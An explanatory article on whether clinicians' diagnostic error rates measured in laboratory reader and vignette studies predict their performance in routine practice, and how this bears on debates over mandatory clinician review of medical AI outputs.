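# Whether clinician error rates measured in laboratory studies predict error rates in routine practice

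## Error rates, laboratory studies and routine practice

Research on diagnostic error measures how often clinicians reach the wrong conclusion about a patient. Much of it takes place in laboratory studies, where clinicians judge selected cases under test conditions and their answers affect no patient. Routine practice is the ordinary care of patients, with its usual workload, information and consequences. Researchers usually compare clinicians with artificial intelligence (AI) tools in the laboratory. Both sides of the debate over mandatory clinician review then cite the resulting error rates. Mandatory review, a common rule in medicine, requires a clinician to check an AI tool's output before it affects a patient.

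In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, solved 85.5% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one practising physicians from the US and UK, with five to twenty years of experience, averaged 20% on the cases they completed. A peer-reviewed version followed in 2026. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reported a score of 83% for the tool, and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) described it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

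These physicians plainly diagnose more than 20% of their own patients correctly, since no hospital would keep a doctor who got four diagnoses in five wrong. The 304 cases were hard, and the physicians worked without textbooks, peers or AI tools (Medical Economics, 2025). Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such conditions strip away the complexity of real clinical practice. It is harder to say what the figure implies about the same doctors at work, or whether having them check the tool's answers would do good or harm.

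### What an error rate contains

Researchers mark answers right or wrong against a reference standard, which is the evidence they take as the truth, such as a biopsy, later follow-up of the patient or the verdict of an expert panel. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that pathology settles some diagnoses, but that expert opinion often decides whether a radiologist erred, and that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious practitioners. Some of the errors a study counts may therefore be disagreements with its expert panel.

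Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the clinician or machine identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the clinician or machine correctly clears. Prevalence, written p below, is the share of cases in a set or a population that have the disease. In a laboratory study the researcher sets the prevalence, and Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, list budget, convenience and the availability of patients among the things that influence the choice. The overall error rate combines all three quantities:

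overall error rate = p(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

The left-hand term represents missed disease and the right-hand term represents false alarms. For example, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% might read 20,000 mammograms from a test set in which half the women have cancer, and another 20,000 from a screening population in which one woman in 200 does.

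| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 8,500 | 85 |
| Cancers missed | 1,500 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| Overall error rate | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Share of positive calls that are correct | 89% | 4% |

The two overall error rates are similar, but most errors in the test set are missed cancers, whereas more than 99% of errors in screening are false alarms. In screening, a positive call is nearly always wrong. A radiologist who cleared every woman without looking would have an error rate of 50% in the test set but only 0.5% in screening, lower than the competent reader's 10% despite finding no cancers. An overall error rate means little unless it is reported with the prevalence and the rates of both kinds of error.

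In real screening, too, most of the women examined do not have cancer. Belgian data in *Breast cancer screening in women taking hormone replacement therapy needs updating* show that for every 200 women screened, ten have a second mammogram, four have more invasive examinations, and doctors find one cancer.

Prevalence can also change overall accuracy a lot, even when the test itself stays the same. Grunau and Linn rework a textbook study of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken under exertion, which had a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91% for coronary disease. The test was right for 71% of the people in the original study, 65% of whom had the disease. It would be right for about 89% of patients where 5% have the disease and for 63% where 90% do.

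### Why the threshold moves

The arithmetic above held sensitivity and specificity constant while prevalence changed. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the measures that prevalence does not affect. This is true of software with a fixed cut-off, provided the cases are otherwise alike. Clinicians' sensitivity and specificity are less stable. Findings vary in how suspicious they look, and each clinician has a decision threshold, which is how suspicious a finding must be before they act on it. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

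The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the clinician distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of the threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose a clinician sees a particular finding. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of that finding in a person with the disease divided by its probability in a person without it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that this patient is ill equal the odds before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Acting is the cheaper choice, on average, when the odds of disease times the cost of a miss exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, that gives:

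act when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The US National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* derives the same rule by calculus, with the right-hand side as the slope of the ROC curve at its best point. In its example, a missed cancer takes away half a year of life and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year. At a prevalence of 10%, the clinician should act on any finding with a likelihood ratio above 0.9, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83% on the example's curve. At a prevalence of 1%, the required ratio rises to 9.9, and the best point on the curve has a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99%.

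A clinician who misses 20% of cancers in one population should therefore miss 58% in the other, where cancer is rarer, even though her skill is the same. She has raised her threshold because, when a disease is rare, nearly everyone with a mildly suspicious finding is healthy. If prevalence falls from 50% in a test set to 0.5% in a screening population, and each type of error is as harmful as before, the evidence she should require grows by a factor of 199.

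The harms of each kind of error matter as much as the prevalence, and screening programmes weigh them differently. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 Dutch radiologists record a suspicion score for each mammogram during their normal screening sessions, which yielded 40,829 scored readings and an AUC of 0.91. The radiologists judged 2.26% of the readings abnormal. Raising that share by one percentage point would find an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings, and lowering it by one point would miss 0.65 more. That is about 34 extra abnormal readings for each additional cancer found, but only about 15 fewer for each additional cancer missed. Someone who is content with the present threshold is therefore willing to accept somewhere between 15 and 34 extra abnormal readings to find one more cancer. The paper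 also cites two US studies that put the best recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) at 12% to 14% and at 7% to 9%.

In the laboratory there is no patient, so neither a miss nor a false alarm does any harm. The ratio of the two harms is then undefined, and the rule no longer sets a threshold. Readers have to rely on something else, perhaps habit, the instructions, or the wish not to miss cancers the experimenters have included. If a miss still bothers them a little and a false alarm does not, their threshold drops. This fits the results of *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, in which five experienced readers, free to recall as many women as they liked, recalled between 18.5% and 34%, compared with an Australian target of 10% for a first screening. The researchers suggest that the readers knew no patient would come back, expected a set with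 extra cancers, and lacked the histories and earlier images they normally use.

A larger test came from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, took mammograms of women with dense breasts from a big prospective screening trial, DMIST, and built five laboratory sets from them with different shares of cancer. Twenty radiologists read each set. The digital images in three of the sets, those with a screening-like mix of healthy women, gave these results beside the trial's own:

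| Setting | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Laboratory, low prevalence | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Laboratory, medium prevalence | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Laboratory, high prevalence | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

Within the laboratory, the AUC hardly changed as cancer became more common, but readers recalled more readily, as the threshold rule predicts. Specificity fell by 30 points from the trial to the laboratory but by only eight across the whole laboratory range, and prevalence probably does not explain all of the larger drop. The laboratory readers had no earlier mammograms to compare and no patients to manage. Their images had also been processed differently, which may have made cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue.

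### What the studies look like

A reader study is a laboratory study in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of medical images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a common design in which several radiologists interpret the same patients' images with each of two methods, in random order, often with at least a month between readings so that they forget the cases. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists, from residents to consultants, read 500 mammograms. Half of the cases were malignant.

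That is an enriched test set, one with far more disease than clinicians meet in practice. Researchers enrich test sets because, at a prevalence of 0.5%, they would need about 50,000 mammograms to collect the 250 cancers in the Singapore set. DMIST did enrol that many women (49,528). Reader studies also tend to have few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six per study. In 73% of the studies the readers had no clinical information about the patient, and in about a fifth the researchers deliberately picked difficult cases.

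Vignette studies use written patient cases instead of images and ask clinicians questions about them. The simplest studies provide the history, examination and test results, ask for a diagnosis or a next step, and compare the answer with a key. In Microsoft's more elaborate version, physicians began with a short abstract and had to request each further finding from a language model, and every test had a price. Even so, someone had already put the patient's case into writing, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to notice the rash or think to ask about the holiday.

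| | Reader study | Vignette study | Routine practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Often half the cases have the disease | Cases with a known answer, often unusual ones | Disease is often rare, and many complaints are minor |
| Information | Images, usually without history or earlier images | Findings already in words | Records, earlier images and the patient, with gaps and mistakes |
| Time | Long sessions of nothing but test cases | One case at a time, without interruption | Interruptions and queues, but also the chance to wait and see |
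| Colleagues | None | Usually none | Second readers, specialists, referring doctors |
| Consequences | None for any patient | None for any patient | Treatment, delay, anxiety, expense |
| Knowledge of being tested | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

These differences do not all affect error rates in the same direction. Missing information should make laboratory readers look worse than they are, though the effect may be modest. In a 1997 study that Brady cites, five radiologists read plain X-rays with 77% accuracy without clinical information and 80% with it. Colleagues usually help, but not always. Dutch screening uses two readers for every mammogram and a third to settle disputes. In van der Waal and colleagues' data, this process twice overruled a radiologist's suspicion about a woman who turned out to have cancer within two years.

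AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several reader studies in which the time per case fell by 9% to 23% as the session went on, and the longest sessions showed signs of falling sensitivity or rising specificity. Fatigue could explain these changes, but so could readers gradually adjusting to an enriched set. If readers were adjusting, the drift would not occur in a clinic.

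Readers' awareness that they are being tested is the hardest of the differences to remove. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, researchers told readers that about half the lesions were malignant, so that an undisclosed surplus of cancers would not distort their thresholds. This makes the test fairer but no more like screening. A few teams have gone further and compared judgements of the same films in test and clinic. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, for example, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test cases unannounced into radiologists' ordinary work.

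### Level, ranking and gap

The claim that a laboratory result "predicts" practice may mean any of three things. The first is that error rates are similar in both settings, so radiologists who miss 15% of cancers in the test also miss about 15% at work. The second is that clinicians rank in the same order, so whoever does best in the test also does best with patients. The third is that the difference between two ways of working is similar, so an AI tool that cuts misses by five percentage points in the study also cuts them by about five points in the clinic.

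If every reader lowers the threshold by the same amount in the laboratory, the study will get the error rates wrong but may still rank the readers correctly. The average rate may be right if some readers relax when no patient is at stake while others try harder, but the ranking will then be useless. In theory, a study should best predict the difference in error rates between two ways of working, because a distortion that affects both equally should largely cancel out. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool could then rely on that difference even if it distrusted both rates.

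The cancelling cannot be taken for granted, as the mammography study by Gallas and colleagues shows. In the DMIST trial, digital mammography clearly outperformed film for women with dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68. In all five sets of the laboratory study, film came out slightly ahead, by 0.005 to 0.047, though none of the differences met the study's standard for statistical significance. The comparison was stable across prevalences but did not match the trial. Gallas and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different statistical methods and to the image processing, since the trial's original software was no longer available and nobody had calibrated the monitors. If they are right, digital's advantage disappeared for reasons that had little to do with how radiologists behave when no patient is at stake.

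The effects of test conditions are less likely to cancel out in Microsoft's comparison, because they affected the two sides unequally. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who question one another's reasoning, while each human physician worked without colleagues or reference books. The gap between MAI-DxO's 85.5% and the physicians' 20% therefore includes whatever those resources would have added to the physicians' score, and that effect can't be isolated from the study's results.

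For mandatory review, the relevant gap is between the errors the tool makes on its own and the errors that remain after a clinician has checked its output. A doctor who would solve one in five of these cases unaided might still recognise a wrong answer when she sees it, or might reject a right one. Her unaided score cannot show which she would do more often.

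## Three views on whether error rates can settle the review question

Doctors and researchers who have read much the same studies disagree about mandatory clinician review. Some would drop it for tasks where the machine errs less than clinicians do. Others would keep it because they think the studies underestimate clinicians' accuracy and because someone has to be accountable for what happens to the patient. A third group trusts neither the studies nor the reviewer, and wants hospitals to measure how well clinicians and machines perform together on real patients.

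The argument reached the general press in August 2026. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published an essay predicting that doctors who check AI will soon make care worse. Within days the AMA released a framework that kept physicians at the centre of care. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quoted the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who said physicians "have to be in the loop".

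### Dividing the work

Medical computing has long relied on the assumption that a person working with a computer will perform better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this assumption the fundamental theorem of informatics and acknowledges that recent results contradict it.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, challenged the assumption for radiology in a July 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports their argument that radiologists don't know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. Sometimes radiologists defer to a wrong suggestion, which is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. At other times they dismiss a correct one, which Rajpurkar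 calls automation neglect in an interview for *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025).

Rajpurkar and Topol propose dividing the work between the AI and the radiologist. The AI might gather background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images, or the radiologist might interpret first and leave the AI to draft the report. In both arrangements, the radiologist makes the diagnosis. According to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol prefer a third arrangement, case allocation, in which the AI diagnoses some cases alone, radiologists diagnose others alone, and the two share the rest. For instance, a screening tool could clear the normal images and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in the field.

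Jonas Muff, chief executive of the Berlin company Vara, makes a similar case for breast screening and would profit if programmes accepted it. He argues that programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram even though about 97% turn out normal and radiologists are in short supply. Vara sells software that won European certification in September 2026 to report the most clearly normal mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms.

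Nina Kottler, a radiologist at the US group Radiology Partners, gives Orenstein a statistical reason why machines are suited to clearing healthy people. When disease is rare, nearly everyone the tool clears is healthy. But that would also be true of a tool that cleared everyone. In the earlier screening example, the competent reader's "all clear" is right 99.9% of the time, and an "all clear" given without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. The share of cancers that are wrongly cleared is a more useful measure.

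In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go much further than Rajpurkar and Topol. They argue that language models already rival or beat doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work alone by 2030. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser. Two of his co-authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider that Neal Khosla runs.

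Emanuel and colleagues' case against review draws on two surveys of the research, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI had been better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors using AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that doctors may distrust the AI's advice, and that those who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it. In about 75% of studies on such distrust, people distrusted algorithmic advice even after hearing that it was more accurate than they were, and highly trained experts distrusted it most.

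The argument is partly arithmetic. A reviewer corrects some of the machine's wrong outputs, and the share she corrects is her catch rate, c. She also changes some right outputs to wrong ones, and that share is her wrongful override rate, w. If the machine alone has an error rate of e, then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches half of the machine's mistakes and spoils 2% of its right answers. In 10,000 cases she would have these effects:

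| | Machine wrong in 10% of cases | Machine wrong in 1% | Machine wrong in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewer introduces | 180 | 198 | 200 |
| Errors after review | 680 | 248 | 205 |

This reviewer helps as long as the AI errs in more than about 4% of cases. Below that rate she does more harm than good, even if her own performance stays the same. Emanuel uses the right-hand case in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, where he says that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making a mistake than finding one. At that accuracy, a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors would break even only if she spoiled no more than about one right answer in 2,000.

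All errors count equally in the table, but a hospital would not weigh them equally. In the middle column, the reviewer prevents 50 errors and introduces 198. Review would still be worthwhile if the 50 were missed cancers, the 198 were unnecessary recalls, and one missed cancer did more harm than four unnecessary recalls.

A hospital that acts on this argument assumes that several laboratory findings will hold in routine practice. The machine must stay accurate on the hospital's own patients, and clinicians must remain less accurate than the machine, even if the gap narrows. Clinicians must also catch the machine's errors, and wrongly override its correct answers, at rates similar to those in the studies. Case allocation further requires the machine to be accurate on the particular cases assigned to it, which its average accuracy over all cases does not establish.

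Supporters of dividing the work admit much of this. Muff says in Vara (2026) that even the best model's performance can shift outside the controlled conditions of a study. His company therefore monitors each site and returns a site to full radiologist reading if cancer detection, recall or other signals drift too far. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. Southwick reports that Topol called their essay's claim "unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Topol had made the same complaint to Fortune (2020) about earlier AI studies, many of which he found "artificial" and "contrived". He and Rajpurkar also reject complete automation on present evidence and ask for pilot programmes in working clinics.

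Emanuel and colleagues also disagree with Rajpurkar, Topol and Muff about where to start. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues make an exception of radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Rajpurkar, Topol and Muff want to hand over cases in radiology. Both positions could be right, because clearing obviously normal images is easier than outperforming radiologists on everything.

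### Keeping a clinician answerable

Many clinicians reply that these contests leave out most of what they do. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient, ask more questions, call a colleague, order tests and see the patient again later. Doctors often start with a provisional diagnosis and revise it as the illness develops. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* argues that tests of medical reasoning, like licensing examinations, isolate complex reasoning but do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Whyte told Axios more bluntly that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

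Some also think that studies of doctors working with AI underestimate how well the two can do together. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Orenstein that where AI alone did better than an expert using AI, the result showed that clinicians need training in how to use it. Kottler's practice tried several models on thousands of examinations and found that the models caught disease physicians missed, while physicians who understood the technology caught disease the models missed. If so, comparing average error rates is the wrong way to judge a reviewer. A radiologist who makes more mistakes than the model can still catch many of its errors, provided the two fail on different patients and she can tell which of them is wrong. The second condition is hard to meet, and Rajpurkar thinks radiologists don't meet it.

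Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, also favours combining doctors with AI. According to Emanuel and colleagues' summary of his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be the "economy class".

The laboratory comparison is unfair to clinicians only if working conditions help them more than they would help the machine, and by enough to close the gap the laboratory found. Clinicians presumably do better with a full history and a patient in front of them, but the machine might too. The medical record probably gives clinicians less of an advantage than it once did. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School, both physicians who want doctors to stay in charge, grant that AI can match or exceed doctors when diagnosing from electronic health records as well as from written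 cases. Clinicians still have information that never reaches a record, such as how ill someone looks, and the chance to watch and wait.

The clinician must also be using these advantages when she reviews. A family doctor who has known a patient for ten years knows a great deal that helps her judge the machine's suggestion, but a radiologist approving AI reports all morning may have no more contact with the patients than a reader in a laboratory.

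In *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, Parsons and Rodman concede a good deal about diagnosis and base their case on the decisions that follow it (quoted at length in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They argue that choosing treatments, tests and follow-up has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines reflect the people whom researchers studied, and many patients have other illnesses, circumstances or goals. An 85-year-old with an early cancer might reasonably refuse the recommended operation because she would rather spend the summer at home than recovering in hospital. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, and in their view "someone must answer for that deviation".

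They see taking responsibility for the outcome as the clinician's lasting role. A doctor who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences, and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. AI can improve the information behind the decision, but however accurate it becomes, it cannot take responsibility for the outcome. Parsons is equally relaxed about diagnosis in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, written for the general public, where he says there is a good chance that a chatbot is correct when it tells a father that his feverish toddler has an ear infection.

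The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, also appeals to professional duty. According to a summary by epocrates, its September 2026 position paper bases the proper use of AI on a code of ethics that puts patient care above self-interest. The college wants AI limited to a supportive role.

If Parsons and Rodman are right about departures from the guideline, some treatment overrides that studies count as wrong may be good medicine. A study that marks treatment decisions against the guideline would count the 85-year-old's doctor as wrongly overriding the machine. This problem hardly arises with mammograms, because whether a woman has cancer doesn't depend on her goals.

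Parsons and Rodman's accountability argument does not depend on whether laboratory error rates predict error rates in practice, because it would hold even if the machine never made a wrong diagnosis. However, they say ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who approves outputs she has no time to read does not meet that standard, even if she technically complies with a review rule. The argument also applies to fewer decisions than mandatory review does. It is strong for the choice between surgery and waiting, but much weaker for whether a second radiologist, or any radiologist, must look at a plainly normal mammogram.

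### Measuring the clinician and the machine together

Regulators who require review rely on the reviewer to notice when something is wrong. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human vigilance is too unreliable for this and suggests designing systems to support it. Wachter still expects the best care to come from doctors using AI, which is compatible with the paper's argument if the support comes from good design and not from telling doctors to pay attention.

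More accurate models may make the problem worse. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns of a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians may become less watchful when a model is rarely wrong and fail to catch its few errors. If a doctor reviews 100 outputs a day and the model errs in 10% of cases, she meets ten errors daily and has good reason to look hard. At an error rate of 0.1%, she meets one error every ten working days, after correctly approving about a thousand outputs.

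Emanuel worries about doctors who overrule the machine too often, whereas AHRQ worries about doctors who stop checking its output. Emanuel's argument requires the wrongful override rate, w, to stay well above zero, but a loss of vigilance pushes the catch rate, c, towards zero, and probably w too. If a reviewer approves everything, both rates are zero and the machine's error rate is unchanged. Her review takes time and money and may falsely reassure patients and regulators, but it introduces no errors. One doctor could show both faults, overruling the machine on a case she feels strongly about and approving the next fifty without checking them.

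Working conditions also limit what a reviewer can do. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is short. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) describes review that becomes cursory approval under time pressure, and calls this oversight symbolic.

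*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) shows how incentives can also push a clinician to accept an AI output she disagrees with. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

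In most laboratory studies, overriding the machine involves no paperwork or legal risk. Clinicians may therefore override this kind of warning more often in studies than at work, both wrongly and correctly. If so, laboratory results could exaggerate both the harm that supporters of dividing the work attribute to reviewers and the protection that regulators expect from them. This prediction about incentives needs testing in a clinic.

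Review might still work under four conditions that Duke Health's *Comment* attributes to Davy van de Sande and two co-authors: the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and be able to intervene in practice. Readers in a laboratory study usually have the authority and the ability to intervene automatically, because nobody stops them from changing an answer, but hospitals have to arrange all four conditions.

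Even a low error rate after review might not mean that patients fare better. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this argument in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to Emanuel. He points out that decades of quality improvement work in medicine have shown that a better score on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, need not produce better care. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. He asks for real-world comparisons that measure patients' outcomes, their experience and any unintended harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly warns that most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated or structured cases and do not establish safety in real care.

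Measuring error rates in routine practice relies least on laboratory results, but it still rests on assumptions. The main one is that laboratory error rates for the clinician, the machine and the two together are too unreliable to act on, which could prove wrong for some tasks. Another is that field results apply beyond the setting where they were measured. Results from a hospital with plenty of radiologists and modern scanners may have little relevance to a rural clinic with neither, or to the same hospital after it changes its software.

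The most practical objection is that field trials are slow, and models may be out of date before anyone publishes the results. PRAIM, a large German study of AI in breast screening, stopped screening women in February 2023 and was published in 2025, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes. Language models change faster than mammography software. Emanuel and colleagues reviewed articles published since January 2024, and most of the studies did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and began to appear in late 2024.

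Research takes even longer when errors are rare. To observe 100 errors by a machine that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 100,000 cases and a way to know the correct answer in each. If reviewers caught half of those 100 errors, the estimate of their catch rate would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Emanuel also described a circular problem to Southwick. AI needs testing in real clinics, but the lack of settled rules on regulation, liability and payment inhibits the tests. If the machine really is better, patients receive worse care during the wait.

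One reply is to measure continuously instead of waiting for a single conclusive result. A 2025 report from a *JAMA* summit on AI, described by Stanford Medicine (2025), calls for monitoring that continues after a product reaches patients, as drug surveillance does. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. Monitoring can show that something has changed, but without a comparison group it cannot easily show whether review made patients safer.

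The objection also applies to the evidence against review. Rajpurkar told Orenstein that what researchers know about radiologists' biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that systems that can detect many conditions at once might "completely change this equation". A 2024 experiment with an old model is out of date in the same way as a field trial, even if it took only a month to run.

Some of the opponents have found a compromise. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that Wachter and Emanuel, with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania, have jointly endorsed licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. New doctors pass examinations and then work under supervision, without first being tested in a randomised trial. An AI tool licensed this way could be used with patients while its supervisors collected the evidence, though someone would still have to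 decide how good the evidence must be before the supervision ends.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute comes down to four factual questions, and each position needs different answers to them.

| Question | Needed for dividing the work | Needed for the unfair-comparison argument | Needed for insisting on measurement in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do clinicians err in routine practice? | More often than the machine on the tasks it would take over | Much less often than in the laboratory | A rate that laboratory figures do not reveal |
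| Does an individual's test performance match her performance at work? | Closely enough to show who should handle which cases | Poorly, because tests omit skills that matter with patients | Too loosely to replace observation at work |
| Do gains found in studies survive in everyday care? | Yes, for the machine working alone | Yes, for trained clinicians using AI | Not dependably |
| How well do reviewers correct the machine? | They spoil more than they fix once the machine is good enough | They fix more than they spoil, given training and time | It depends on workload and design, and may decline as errors become rarer |

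The answers may differ between tasks, so no single position has to be right for all of them. Reviewers might be worth having for rare diseases but useless for plainly normal mammograms. The first question is especially awkward for anyone who cites error rates with confidence. Emanuel, who wants to let the machines work alone, conceded to Southwick that nobody has a good estimate of how often doctors get the diagnosis wrong: "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high."

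Whether a clinician should answer for each decision is a separate question, but research can estimate how many errors that requirement adds. In the earlier table, a reviewer checking a machine that errs in 1% of cases adds 148 errors per 10,000 cases. People who agree on the facts might still disagree about whether personal responsibility justifies those extra errors.

They might also disagree about who should be responsible. Parsons and Rodman want the doctor to be responsible for the decision, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who did not build the system and often cannot see how it works. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and traceability but does not specify how to divide responsibility when a person and a machine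 reach a decision together.

A hospital could maintain accountability without having a clinician check every case. It could make a named doctor, or the developer, answerable for all of a tool's results, as the head of a laboratory answers for samples she never sees. Parsons and Rodman would presumably find this insufficient for treatment decisions, since nobody would have reasoned about the individual patient, but it might be enough for a normal mammogram.

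## How clinicians and machines have been compared

In 1954, long before software could read a mammogram, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the few studies that had tested whether clinicians or statistical rules made better predictions about people. He concluded early on that the evidence strongly favoured statistical rules. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an account of his work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology.

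Later studies mostly supported Meehl, but many found no clear difference between clinicians and mechanical methods. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour in which either a person or a mechanical method, such as an equation, combined the data. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. In about half of the studies, then, neither was clearly more accurate.

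Meehl's question was about predictions, which researchers can check against what later happened, such as whether a man on parole offended again. Diagnoses are often harder to check. Somebody usually has to decide what was wrong with the patient, and the clinicians' error rate in a diagnostic study depends on who decides and how.

### Mammograms and other images

Two early reviews of deep learning (software that learns from large numbers of examples) found few fair comparisons with clinicians. In 2019 Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 imaging studies, of which only 14 tested software and clinicians on the same images. In those, the software detected 87% of the disease and the clinicians 86%. A year later Nagendran and colleagues examined 81 non-randomised studies comparing deep learning with clinicians. Nine collected their cases prospectively, and only six took place in a real clinical setting.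 The typical study compared the software with four experts. The software in both reviews is now obsolete, but the usual design of a reader study has changed much less.

*Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm* (Chen, Taib and Darker, 2023) compared a commercial AI tool with 552 people in Britain who had read the same mammograms. It used two test sets, each with 60 challenging cases, from PERFORMS, a scheme that assesses people who read mammograms for the national screening programme. The readers were 315 radiologists, 206 radiographers and 31 other breast clinicians, according to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*. Applied Radiology's *AI Performs Comparable to Humans in Reading Mammograms* reports that they made up 68% of the programme's readers, so they were doing a version of their usual work.

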